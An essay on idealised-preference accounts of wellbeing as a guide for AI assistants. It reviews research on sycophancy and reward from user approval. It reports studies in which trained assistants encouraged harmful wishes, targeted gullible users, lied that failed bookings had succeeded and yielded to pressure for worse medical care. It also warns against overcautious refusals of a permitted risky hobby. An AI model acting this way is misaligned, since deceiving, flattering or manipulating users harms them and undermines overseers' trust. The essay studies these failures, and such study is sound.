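# What a user would want if healthy and informed: idealised accounts of wellbeing as a guide for AI systems

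## What an AI system can be asked to serve

An AI assistant is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person in ordinary language. Developers mostly build assistants to do what users ask and to give answers that people approve of. For a recipe or a tax form, that is close enough to helping. But people sometimes ask for things, or approve of answers, that are bad for them, so an assistant that gets better at satisfying requests and winning approval does not necessarily get better at helping.

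Philosophers have long suggested that when a person's current wants are a poor guide to their good, what they would want under better conditions, such as knowing the facts or having slept, might be a better one. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who considered whether a person's good is what they would desire if they could foresee perfectly what getting it would be like. In 1971, John Rawls tied a person's good to the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, and later writers recast the improved self as an advisor to the actual one. The practical question is whether such an account can give an AI assistant something better to serve than the wishes of people who are ill, misinformed or manipulated, without licensing it to overrule everyone else.

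Four hypothetical users show the range of cases an idealised account of wellbeing must handle. The first has misread a medicine label, mistaking the maximum daily dose for a single dose, and asks her assistant to remind her to take that amount every six hours. The second is in a manic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and great confidence. He asks for help moving all his savings into a business he thought of a few days ago. The third has talked with the assistant most evenings for months. Those conversations have led her to see her parents and brother as holding her back, and she now wants help writing a letter to break off contact with them. The fourth is healthy, rested and sober, has read the accident figures, and wants help planning his first season of wingsuit flying.

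The wingsuit flyer's case is a check against excessive caution. A designer could easily build an assistant that protects the other three people by refusing anything that looks risky or drastic, but that assistant would fail him completely.

### What makes a life go well

Wellbeing, in the philosophical sense, is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also calls this "prudential value", to distinguish it from moral and aesthetic value. A donation to charity may be morally good and benefit the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the donor. Health is part of wellbeing on most views, but few people think it is the whole. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families.

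Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The standard test case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as those of writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. If only pleasure counts, plugging in seems an excellent choice. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake, and many readers agree, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case alone.

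Desire theorists hold that what is good for us is getting what we want, at least where we want it for its own sake. What we want has to actually happen, and feeling satisfied is neither necessary nor enough, so the would-be novelist on the machine has gained nothing she wanted except perhaps the experience. Heathwood gives the awkward case of a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what he would want if he knew, and vividly appreciated, all the non-evaluative facts. Heathwood thinks the theory does not need this restriction. On his view, eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him on balance, because it frustrates his later desires not to be sick and to go on a hike. On either account the man should not eat the pie, and the user with the medicine label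 is in much the same position.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person in a way that can't be reduced to pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. If someone truly has no interest in having friends, an objective list theorist can say that his life still lacks something, while a desire theorist would say that friends would do him no good. Heathwood finds the desire theorist's verdict at least as plausible. Critics call the objective list verdict elitist, and one reply is that an elitist theory can still be true.

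In daily life, the three families mostly lead to the same recommendations, since most people want friends and enjoy having them. An assistant that helped someone keep in touch with a friend would benefit that person according to all three. Their recommendations differ when a person wants something that looks bad for them, as all four users do.

### Six possible targets

A developer could also aim an assistant at something other than wellbeing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets, and discusses them mainly for the simple case of one person and one AI agent. The agent could follow:

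- instructions: what the person tells it to do
- expressed intentions: what the person means by telling it
- revealed preferences: what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer
- informed preferences: what the person would want if they were rational and informed
- interests, or wellbeing: what is best for the person, objectively speaking
- values: what the agent morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it

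Hardly anyone defends literal obedience. King Midas regretted getting exactly what he asked for. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it went in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Intentions are a better target, and reading them correctly takes a good deal of knowledge about language and culture. But an intention can be clear and still be bad, as the manic user's is.

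Revealed preferences are practical to use because a system can observe behaviour, but Gabriel raises several objections to them. Many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, so inferring a person's goals from it is unreliable even with good data. Some choices, such as those people make in emergencies, are too rare to learn from. Ignorance, addiction or giving far too little weight to the future can lead people to choose things that harm them. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Amartya Sen observed that someone with few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivation and want less than they otherwise would.

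The problem is severe in the case of the user who is writing to her family. Her long evenings with the assistant reveal a preference, but the assistant helped to produce it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that more powerful AI may have an incentive to shape users' goals so that they become easier to fulfil. Some people are right to break with their families. Her request is suspect because of how she came to want the break, which can't be seen from the wording of the request or the strength of her wish.

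Informed preferences are those a person would have under improved conditions, and the term covers more than one improvement. In the narrow sense, an informed preference is what a person would want if someone corrected their relevant factual errors. That correction is enough for the user with the medicine label, who wants a different reminder once she understands the label. The manic user may have no factual error to correct. He can know the exact failure rate for new businesses and still want to go ahead, because the episode has disturbed how he weighs what he knows. For him, the relevant preference is the one he would have when well. This is an idealised preference, meaning one formed under improved conditions of any kind. Gabriel's definition requires the person to be rational as well as informed, which might or might not cover his case, depending on what "rational" includes.

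Gabriel has two worries about this target. The first is that using it means correcting the preferences people actually show, and observation alone can't tell us how to correct them. The second, which comes from David Hume, is that someone could have all the facts and be perfectly good at choosing means to their ends, yet still have any end at all, including hurting themselves or other people. An informed preference may therefore be self-harming or unethical, and Gabriel concludes that an AI system may need further limits on what it does. A stricter definition of "rational" could require that the ends be worthwhile, which would rule out a life spent counting blades of grass. But philosophers disagree about whether reason chooses ends, and those who think it does disagree about which ones.

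The part of this objection about self-harm is more serious than the part about harming others. A theory of one person's good cannot be expected to stop that person from wanting to injure a neighbour, and any assistant needs separate moral limits for that. Informed self-harm is a bigger problem because it suggests that the account is wrong about what is good for the person, which is what it is meant to explain. But a filter that removed every preference for danger would also remove the wingsuit flyer's. The account allows his preference because it does not restrict what people may want for its own sake, which is also why Hume's point is troubling. An account of the user's good needs some way to distinguish him from a person who knowingly wants to be hurt.

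Aiming directly at interests avoids the difficulty by specifying in advance what those interests are. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about the core elements of wellbeing, such as health, security and relationships, than about what rationality demands, and that an AI system built to serve them would not act imprudently or assist in self-harm. This is reassuring for three of the users, but it could easily mean a refusal for the flyer. Gabriel also points out that an act such as theft can be in my interest without my being entitled to do it. He ends by favouring values, in the form of principles that let the user direct the system within moral limits. He wants these principles chosen through a fair process that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, which helps more with conflicts between people than with a user whose wishes conflict with their own good.

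Gabriel and colleagues later proposed a tighter formula: the assistant should benefit users when they ask for it and in the way they expect. This combines the user's wellbeing with the user's request, and it suits the flyer well, at least if he is the judge of what benefits him. The manic user asks for the transfer and expects it to go through today, but it is bad for him. Making the transfer therefore wouldn't count as aligned under the formula, which doesn't specify what the assistant should do instead.

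### How approval trains an assistant

Approval is the target on which developers can most easily collect data. An approval signal is a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses that developers use to train or tune a system. In the standard procedure, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people see two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model (*WorldPM*, 2025), to give any response a single score. In the usual version, if two responses have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person picks the one with score a is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as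 possible. The developers then have the assistant write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with.

The assistant is trained to give responses that people are predicted to pick, and the formula has no term for whether a response benefits anyone. According to Lambert, a chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Some labelling forms record how strongly a person prefers one answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The people choosing are often paid raters, and Gabriel and colleagues point out that these raters' preferences can determine how a model treats users quite unlike them.

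Approval is one of several things a developer can reward when training a model. Lambert describes training on approval as one part of a longer process, which also includes imitation of good answers and, for tasks like mathematics, rewards for results that a program can check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers when it sets rewards. It also describes an update, later withdrawn, in which the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and the model became noticeably more eager to please. To reward a model for serving the user's good, a developer would need to know what that good is and how to detect it.

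### The good, the evidence and the permission

When people argue about what assistants should do for their users, they tend to conflate three questions: what is good for the user, how a system could know it, and what the system may do about it. "People know best what is good for them" is a claim about evidence. It can be true even if wellbeing is objective, because people usually know the most about their own lives. "It's her decision" is a claim about permission, and it can be true even when she is plainly wrong about what is good for her.

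The three theories of wellbeing cover only what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no theory of wellbeing has direct moral implications. Someone could hold a highly élitist view of what makes a life go well and still support a strict ban on paternalism, that is, on acting against people's wishes for their own good. Conversely, someone could think that wellbeing is just the satisfaction of desire and still want an assistant to delay a customer's bank transfer for a day, on the grounds that the transfer would frustrate most of what the customer will want next month.

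Every theory of wellbeing faces a problem of evidence. Gabriel and colleagues note that on most definitions nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so researchers rely on proxies such as income, health or self-reports. These proxies can be weak. Even towards the end of life, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing in a study they cite. An assistant in conversation may have less evidence than a survey researcher. It may struggle to tell the manic user from someone about to start a good company, because some people in both situations send rapid messages late at night, full of plans.

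Even if the assistant were certain of the facts and of what is good for him, it would still have to choose how to respond. It could make the transfer, ask him to wait until the morning, suggest that he ring someone he trusts, or decline. Which of these it may do depends on things a theory of wellbeing doesn't cover, such as whose money it is, whether he can undo the transfer, and whether he agreed to such checks while he was well.

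The assistant should help the flyer, and this can be justified in two ways. An objective list theorist who thinks the sport is bad for the flyer can still say that the assistant should help, because the risk is his to take. A theorist of idealised preferences can say that the flyer already has the facts and a clear head, so he wants now what he would want under better conditions, and helping him serves his good.

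## How stated wishes and approval mislead

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, can see what people ask Claude and which answers they like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often talking to Claude could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave them data that outsiders can't get but also a stake in the result.

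A language model rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of distortion, from none to severe. A conversation risks reality distortion if it could leave the user believing something false, as when Claude confirms a man's suspicion that his colleagues are spying on him. Value judgement distortion is a risk when users let the assistant settle moral questions for them, such as whether they are a good person. Action distortion is a risk when they hand over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, for instance by sending a partner Claude's messages word for word.

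Severe ratings were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, meaning that the user seemed to be in acute crisis or otherwise poorly able to judge advice. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

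These figures mostly measure potential for harm rather than actual harm. The authors compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes what patients understand about their own health. The doctor has a lot of potential to disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't do it. Similarly, a user who regularly asks Claude what to do can get a moderate rating for action distortion even if the advice is excellent. The authors also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as users acting on a false belief or coming back to say they regretted a message. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. The authors report that over 95% of them fell within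 one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

Users were usually willing participants. In the reality distortion cases, users brought a belief and asked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and they built on it. This happened far more often than Claude inventing a falsehood, which was rare. In the action cases, users asked for complete scripts for talking to partners, relatives and exes, and some who sent them felt straight away that the words weren't theirs. The woman writing to cut off her family could easily feel the same after sending her message.

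### What the thumbs-up misses

To find out whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

The comparison is weak evidence that users prefer being misled. People who rate conversations are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. But if users generally noticed and disliked what was happening, their ratings should show it, and they don't.

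In cases with signs that distortion had actually occurred, approval was still above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted or judged in ways that didn't fit their own values. The paper's explanation is that the second group often knew something had gone wrong, because regret was one of the signs used to identify them. Approval can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed by the time they give a rating, but users who have been deceived, for example into believing a conspiracy theory, are satisfied because they haven't noticed.

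Developers can train on the scores of a preference model instead of raw thumbs data, and the researchers also tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose the best answer from larger and larger batches. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as the batches grew. Their frequency changed little. This is a better result than the thumbs data suggested, but it also means that the preference model gave users little protection. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that graded the replies was inconsistent, sometimes changing its verdict because a reply had added a phrase like "but you know best".

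### Training on users' ratings

Before most of this evidence existed, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what could happen if a developer trained an assistant directly on thumbs-ups. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the assistant talked with the simulated users, and the researchers then adjusted it towards the highly rated conversations and away from the poorly rated ones.

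An assistant trained on user ratings quickly learned harmful behaviour. In one set of conversations, users said they badly wanted to do something like take drugs or steal, and they rated the assistant well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, users asked for a flight or other booking, and the booking tool failed without their knowledge. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.

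In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is not very realistic. For the therapy-style conversations, the researchers therefore made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that an assistant could win their approval by harmful means. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The assistant learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the gameable users' harmful wishes and giving everyone else sensible advice. This form of personalisation earns the highest total rating when people reward different things, but a developer who looked only at average behaviour would see a well-behaved assistant.

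The obvious safeguards did not work very well. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much, mostly showed no change after the training. Mixing in large amounts of ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and instead started talking users out of the trip.

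They also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, and it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer. Still, this should worry anyone who hopes to solve the problem by instructing an assistant to do what is good for the user, since a model can learn to describe almost anything in those terms.

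The experiments used only simulated users, designed to give exploitable feedback, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which was small even then. We therefore can't use them to estimate how many real users are gameable. They show that if a minority of users is gameable and their ratings go into the reward, a model can learn to pick them out through fairly simple training.

Five months later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The new version flattered people, went along with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company said that some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but that it had released the update because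 trials with a small number of users had gone well. It later concluded that the added ratings had weakened the reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check, though it had made several changes at once and could not attribute the whole problem to the ratings.

OpenAI's mistake was easy to spot because the update flattered everybody, and people complained within days. Flattery aimed at one user in fifty would have drawn far fewer complaints, and the flattered users would have been the least likely to complain.

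### Being told you are right

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy changes what people think and intend to do.

They first measured how common it is across 11 models, and found that assistants endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models said that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit voters aren't an authority on right and wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to those norms.

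Two experiments followed, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person who had asked for advice, and saw either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. On a seven-point scale, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by about two points in the imagined quarrels and one point in the real ones. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by about 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

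The effects held up when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. They also appeared in ordinary people, so a plan to protect only a small group of vulnerable users would not cover everyone affected.

The harm to participants is harder to judge. The researchers measured what people intended to do straight after the conversation, not what they did later. In the live experiment, they also heard only each participant's side of the story, so some of those who became more confident may well have been right. And repairing a relationship isn't always good for the person who repairs it. The experiments do show that participants approved more of the reply that made them surer of themselves, whether or not they had reason to be.

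### Following the advice

People are sceptical of chatbots' advice to some extent, which limits this damage. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI when the reasons it gave were bad. But sycophantic advice can come with good-sounding reasons, and people take advice that seems reasonable.

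The best evidence comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The sample was 2,302 people, representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. The figure was 62% even among people with very severe problems, and people were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice.

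In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so part of the headline figure must come from small suggestions or from people's readiness to say yes in a survey. That still leaves a difference of 16 percentage points.

The advice did not make people better off. Wellbeing dipped for a while among those who had discussed a problem, and at the follow-up they were doing no better or worse than people who had chatted about hobbies. Giving the assistant personal details about users made them somewhat more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and they also reported higher wellbeing than users whose assistant lacked the details. So personalisation may do some good, but it also gives the assistant more influence, which the simulated assistants exploited.

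The trial undermines the inference from "users acted on it" to "it was good for them". Acting on advice is a revealed preference, and here it came with no measurable benefit. But the trial does not show that AI advice is useless. Participants had only one session, and the researchers deliberately avoided the heavy or crisis-driven use that causes most concern and screened out the few harmful replies before anyone saw them. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The advice could also have helped some people and hurt others, leaving an average effect of zero.

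In the two studies in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), with 210 participants, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But the experts judged only the text, since nobody in these comparisons followed the advice and reported back.

People can also keep wanting something after they have stopped enjoying it or getting much out of it, as when they spend an evening scrolling through a phone. A companion assistant that people return to every night may therefore be giving them very little, even though frequent use looks like success to a developer. Kirk and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, ran randomised trials of sustained use and, according to Sharma and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or wellbeing.

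### Giving people what they ask for

Unlike approval, a stated wish comes before the answer, so it can mislead an assistant within a single conversation, without further training. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested this with people who ask on behalf of someone else: parents, pet owners, and adults with elderly parents.

The researchers built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference works. In each, a simulated caregiver consulted a model playing a doctor or vet for up to five turns. Some caregivers just asked questions, while others, given the same medical facts, kept asking for a particular treatment that was worse for the patient.

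Most of the models initially gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of cases. When its initial advice was appropriate, GPT-5.6 Sol later shifted to inappropriate care 3.9% of the time with a neutral caregiver and 33.9% of the time with one who wanted the worse option. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 19.3% and 70.2%. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby's ordinary spit-up, even though it evidently had the right information, since it was still listing its clinical objections.

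The size of the effect is doubtful. Another language model judged whether care was appropriate. When two medical trainees checked a small sample, they found increases of 20 and 17 percentage points where the automatic judge had found 47. The simulated caregivers were also told to persist, which real ones might not do. The models seem to give way, but perhaps less than half as often as reported.

For 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers compared a patient asking for the worse treatment with an adult child asking for it on the patient's behalf. Who asked made almost no difference. The request raised the rate of inappropriate care by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child. We might hope an assistant would be more willing to accept a poor choice from the person who has to live with it. In conversations where a caregiver had pressed for the worse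 option, the models also asked what the patient wanted in only 12.6% of the replies where they first went wrong.

These cases also show a limit of any account of the user's good. A calm, fully informed parent might want the cheaper treatment for their baby because it is better for the parent. Improving the parent's preferences does not make them the baby's, so the assistant first has to work out whose good is at stake.

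### Asking people what they want in general

Perhaps developers could avoid the problems of in-the-moment requests and ratings by asking people for their general priorities. Nearly everyone says they want accurate answers, and an assistant could give accurate answers even when a user would enjoy something else.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked how well people's stated priorities match what they reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, then rated several models' answers to the same prompt. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

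Response length had a stronger association with ratings than any other feature the researchers measured, although the survey did not cover it. A typical increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Wording that sounded like a refusal was associated with a rating about two points lower, and words of caution had almost no association with ratings. When the researchers used features of the text as proxies for the qualities in the survey, people who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give it more weight in their ratings.

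The measures used partly explain this apparent hypocrisy. For example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for "factual and informative". When they instead used other participants' impressions of how factual, safe or helpful each model was, people who put more weight on a quality did give higher ratings to the models that others saw as strong on it. Concrete requests were informative too, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less credit for length. People's stated priorities therefore carry some information, but they are a poor guide to which of two answers people will pick. Adding personal information improved the prediction of those picks by at most 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8% correct.

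People who state the same priority can mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the short descriptions that 1,500 PRISM respondents gave of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some of those who asked for it wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Respondents disagreed outright about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safety limits should be. The answers averaged 40 words, so they are first thoughts rather than considered positions.

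Half of these survey respondents asked for the truth, while participants in the sycophancy experiments gave higher ratings to the assistant that told them they were right. These were different people, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves, though it wouldn't be surprising if many people wanted both. For those who do, it will often be correct to treat the general wish as the real one and the rating as a lapse. But choosing between them requires a view about which conditions make a preference trustworthy, and neither a survey answer nor a rating measures how someone's life is going.

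### Four causes of misleading wishes

A wish can be risky or strange without being defective. The wingsuit flyer knows the facts, is thinking clearly, hasn't been manipulated, and has considered what happens if he crashes. The other three users' wishes mislead because something went wrong in how they formed them or in what they considered. The same is true of much of the approval in these studies. Four causes explain most of these problems, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

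**False belief.** In the booking experiment, the simulated users gave good ratings because they thought they had a ticket. The remedy, as for the woman with the medicine label, is to supply the missing fact and ask again. This is the easiest cause to deal with, but it gets harder when people interpret new facts to fit the belief. Some users in the Claude conversations treated every new event as further evidence that people were after them, and they would probably have treated a correction the same way.

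Mania, intoxication and severe distress can disturb how someone forms or weighs preferences, even if they have the facts right. To learn what a manic user wants when he is well, an assistant might use earlier conversations or instructions he left while well, or wait until he recovers. None of these studies tested these methods. The advice trial avoided people in crisis, and the figure of 1 in 300 comes from a language model's reading of single transcripts, so there is much less evidence about impairment than about flattery.

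A person can easily have both problems. If an assistant tells the manic user that his idea is brilliant and makes up a sales forecast to match, he will need correct figures as well as sleep, because he will still have the false forecast once his head is clear.

**Manipulation** is influence that changes what people believe or want by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. The woman writing to her family might be healthy, rested and right about every fact, and still want the break only because an assistant spent months taking her side. She will give the same answer if the assistant asks again tomorrow, and will probably say that the conversations helped her see the situation clearly. Someone therefore has to look at how her wish came about as well as at her present state. Where the assistant was the influence, it would have been better if developers had not rewarded it for winning her over.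 Whether her earlier or later preferences should then count is a hard question, which researchers have tried to answer with formal models of preference change.

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they see the consequences of a response. Williams and colleagues list this among the reasons why users reward bad behaviour, and it fits the people who were pleased with a message Claude wrote for them but later wished they hadn't sent it. Asking them again a week later would have been enough to learn that they regretted it, and developers could train on ratings that people give once they know how things turned out. But delay only helps if people come to see what went wrong. Most of the users who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed still believed them afterwards, even when they had lost money or relationships as a result, and many would presumably have given Claude another thumbs-up.

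## Building an account from the user's improved preferences

If a friend misreads a timetable, you tell her the right time and ask what she wants to do now. If she is drunk and wants to resign by email, you suggest leaving it until the morning. In both cases, you treat some of her preferences as better guides than others to what is good for her. Since the 1870s, philosophers have tried to turn this habit into a definition of wellbeing.

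Accounts of this kind have developed mostly through revision. Someone proposes a version, someone finds a counterexample, and the next version adds something to handle it. Below, S is a person, such as the user of an assistant, and x is anything she might want or get. "If and only if" means that everything that meets the condition is good for her and nothing else is.

### Supplying the facts

The simplest version takes people's wants as they are.

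*Version 1: x is good for S if and only if S wants x.*

Suppose S wants to drink from a glass on the table because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. The case comes from a post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author, which compares these theories with a proposal for advanced AI. Under version 1, drinking the bleach is good for her, and an assistant with a robot arm should pass her the glass.

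A defender of version 1 can reply that what she wants for its own sake is to quench her thirst, which bleach won't do. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an assistant much, because most requests are for means, like a glass, a flight or a reminder. People can also be wrong about things they want for their own sake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Version 1 also leaves out things that would be good for someone who doesn't want them. Sobel imagines that he has no desire to try pineapple but would love it if he did. Version 1 implies that eating it would do him no good.

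These mistakes come from ignorance, so the next version supplies the facts.

*Version 2: x is good for S if and only if S would want x if she had all the relevant facts.*

This is the informed preference in the narrow sense. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of a pneumonia patient who prefers medicine B because he wrongly believes it is best for him. His informed preference is for medicine A, though nothing he says or does would reveal it. Harsanyi accepts that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

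Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose AI proposal the LessWrong post discusses, describes in a comment how a machine might apply something like version 2. The machine would model how the woman makes decisions, separate what she values from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. She values water and the machine knows which glass holds it, so she gets water. This only works where the machine is right and the user is wrong. It also corrects only beliefs, so it wouldn't help the manic user if he has his facts right.

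### Feeling the facts and thinking clearly

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, considers a man who wants to drink champagne that he knows is sure to disagree with him. The man already has the relevant fact, so version 2 adds nothing. Sidgwick thinks the man has foreseen the bad effects but not "fore-felt" them, meaning that the thought of being ill later puts him off less than the illness itself will. Sidgwick therefore asks what people would want if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual".

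*Version 3: x is good for S if and only if S would now want x if she foresaw all the consequences of every option and fully imagined what they would be like.*

The word "now" rules out the simpler test of letting people act and seeing whether they regret it. Sidgwick rejects that test because some conduct changes what people want. He thinks a man who sinks into the life of a "contented pig" is worse off for it, even if he never regrets it. The same problem arose with the Claude users who acted on conspiracy theories and still believed them afterwards.

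Sidgwick also adjusts for things people think they can't have. Prudent people suppress their desire for perfect health or great wealth when these seem out of reach, but they don't consider them any less good. He therefore asks what the person would desire if they assumed the thing was attainable. Without that assumption, someone who had given up hope of recovering from an illness might seem to have little to gain from recovery.

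Sidgwick still had a reservation about the result, because a prediction of what someone would want leaves out the authority of a calm desire for one's own good. He thought that we rationally ought to follow that desire when other desires conflict with it.

Rawls applied the test to whole plans of life. In the passage that Heathwood quotes, a person's good depends on the plan they would choose after considering what carrying out each plan would be like and working out which would best realise their "more fundamental desires". This adds careful reflection and a ranking of desires, so the value of one thing depends on what else it makes possible or rules out. The manic user might answer "Do you want to start this business?" differently from "Do you want it more than everything else you were saving for?"

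In 1979, Richard Brandt was more specific about how information should change what people want. He described a process called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it survived. He wanted the process to be free of value judgements, so no therapist decides which desires are good.

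According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, going over the facts many times works mainly on odd associations from childhood and on conditioning that has spread too far. In Harsanyi's example of such conditioning, people may resent someone they have just met because his accent reminds them of a bad teacher. They needn't have any false belief about him to correct, but repeatedly going over the facts might wear the resentment away. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational from irrational. That distinction could be useful to an assistant, but drawing it would require a standard of health.

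Harsanyi's essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) covers the widest range of faults. He distinguishes the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences. The first may rest on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice. The second are those they would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Combining this with Sidgwick's vividness gives:

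*Version 4: x is good for S if and only if S would want x if she had all the relevant facts, vividly appreciated them, reasoned carefully and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice.*

The condition about state of mind is an important addition for an assistant because it covers drunkenness, panic and mania. It also gives the designer a lot of power. Harsanyi tries to limit that power by making a person's own wants the final test of what is good for them. On his view, if someone wants something that is bad for them, that want must conflict with what they want at a deeper level.

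Harsanyi illustrates this with a drug addict who decides after careful reflection to quit, then gives in whenever the urge comes. If the addict seems serious about quitting, for instance because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be his informed preference. But if the addict reflects just as carefully and decides he would be better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that too. Harsanyi excludes only preferences that aren't genuine, such as those of a compulsive hand-washer or of someone who has talked himself into liking what is fashionable.

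### Asking the improved self for advice

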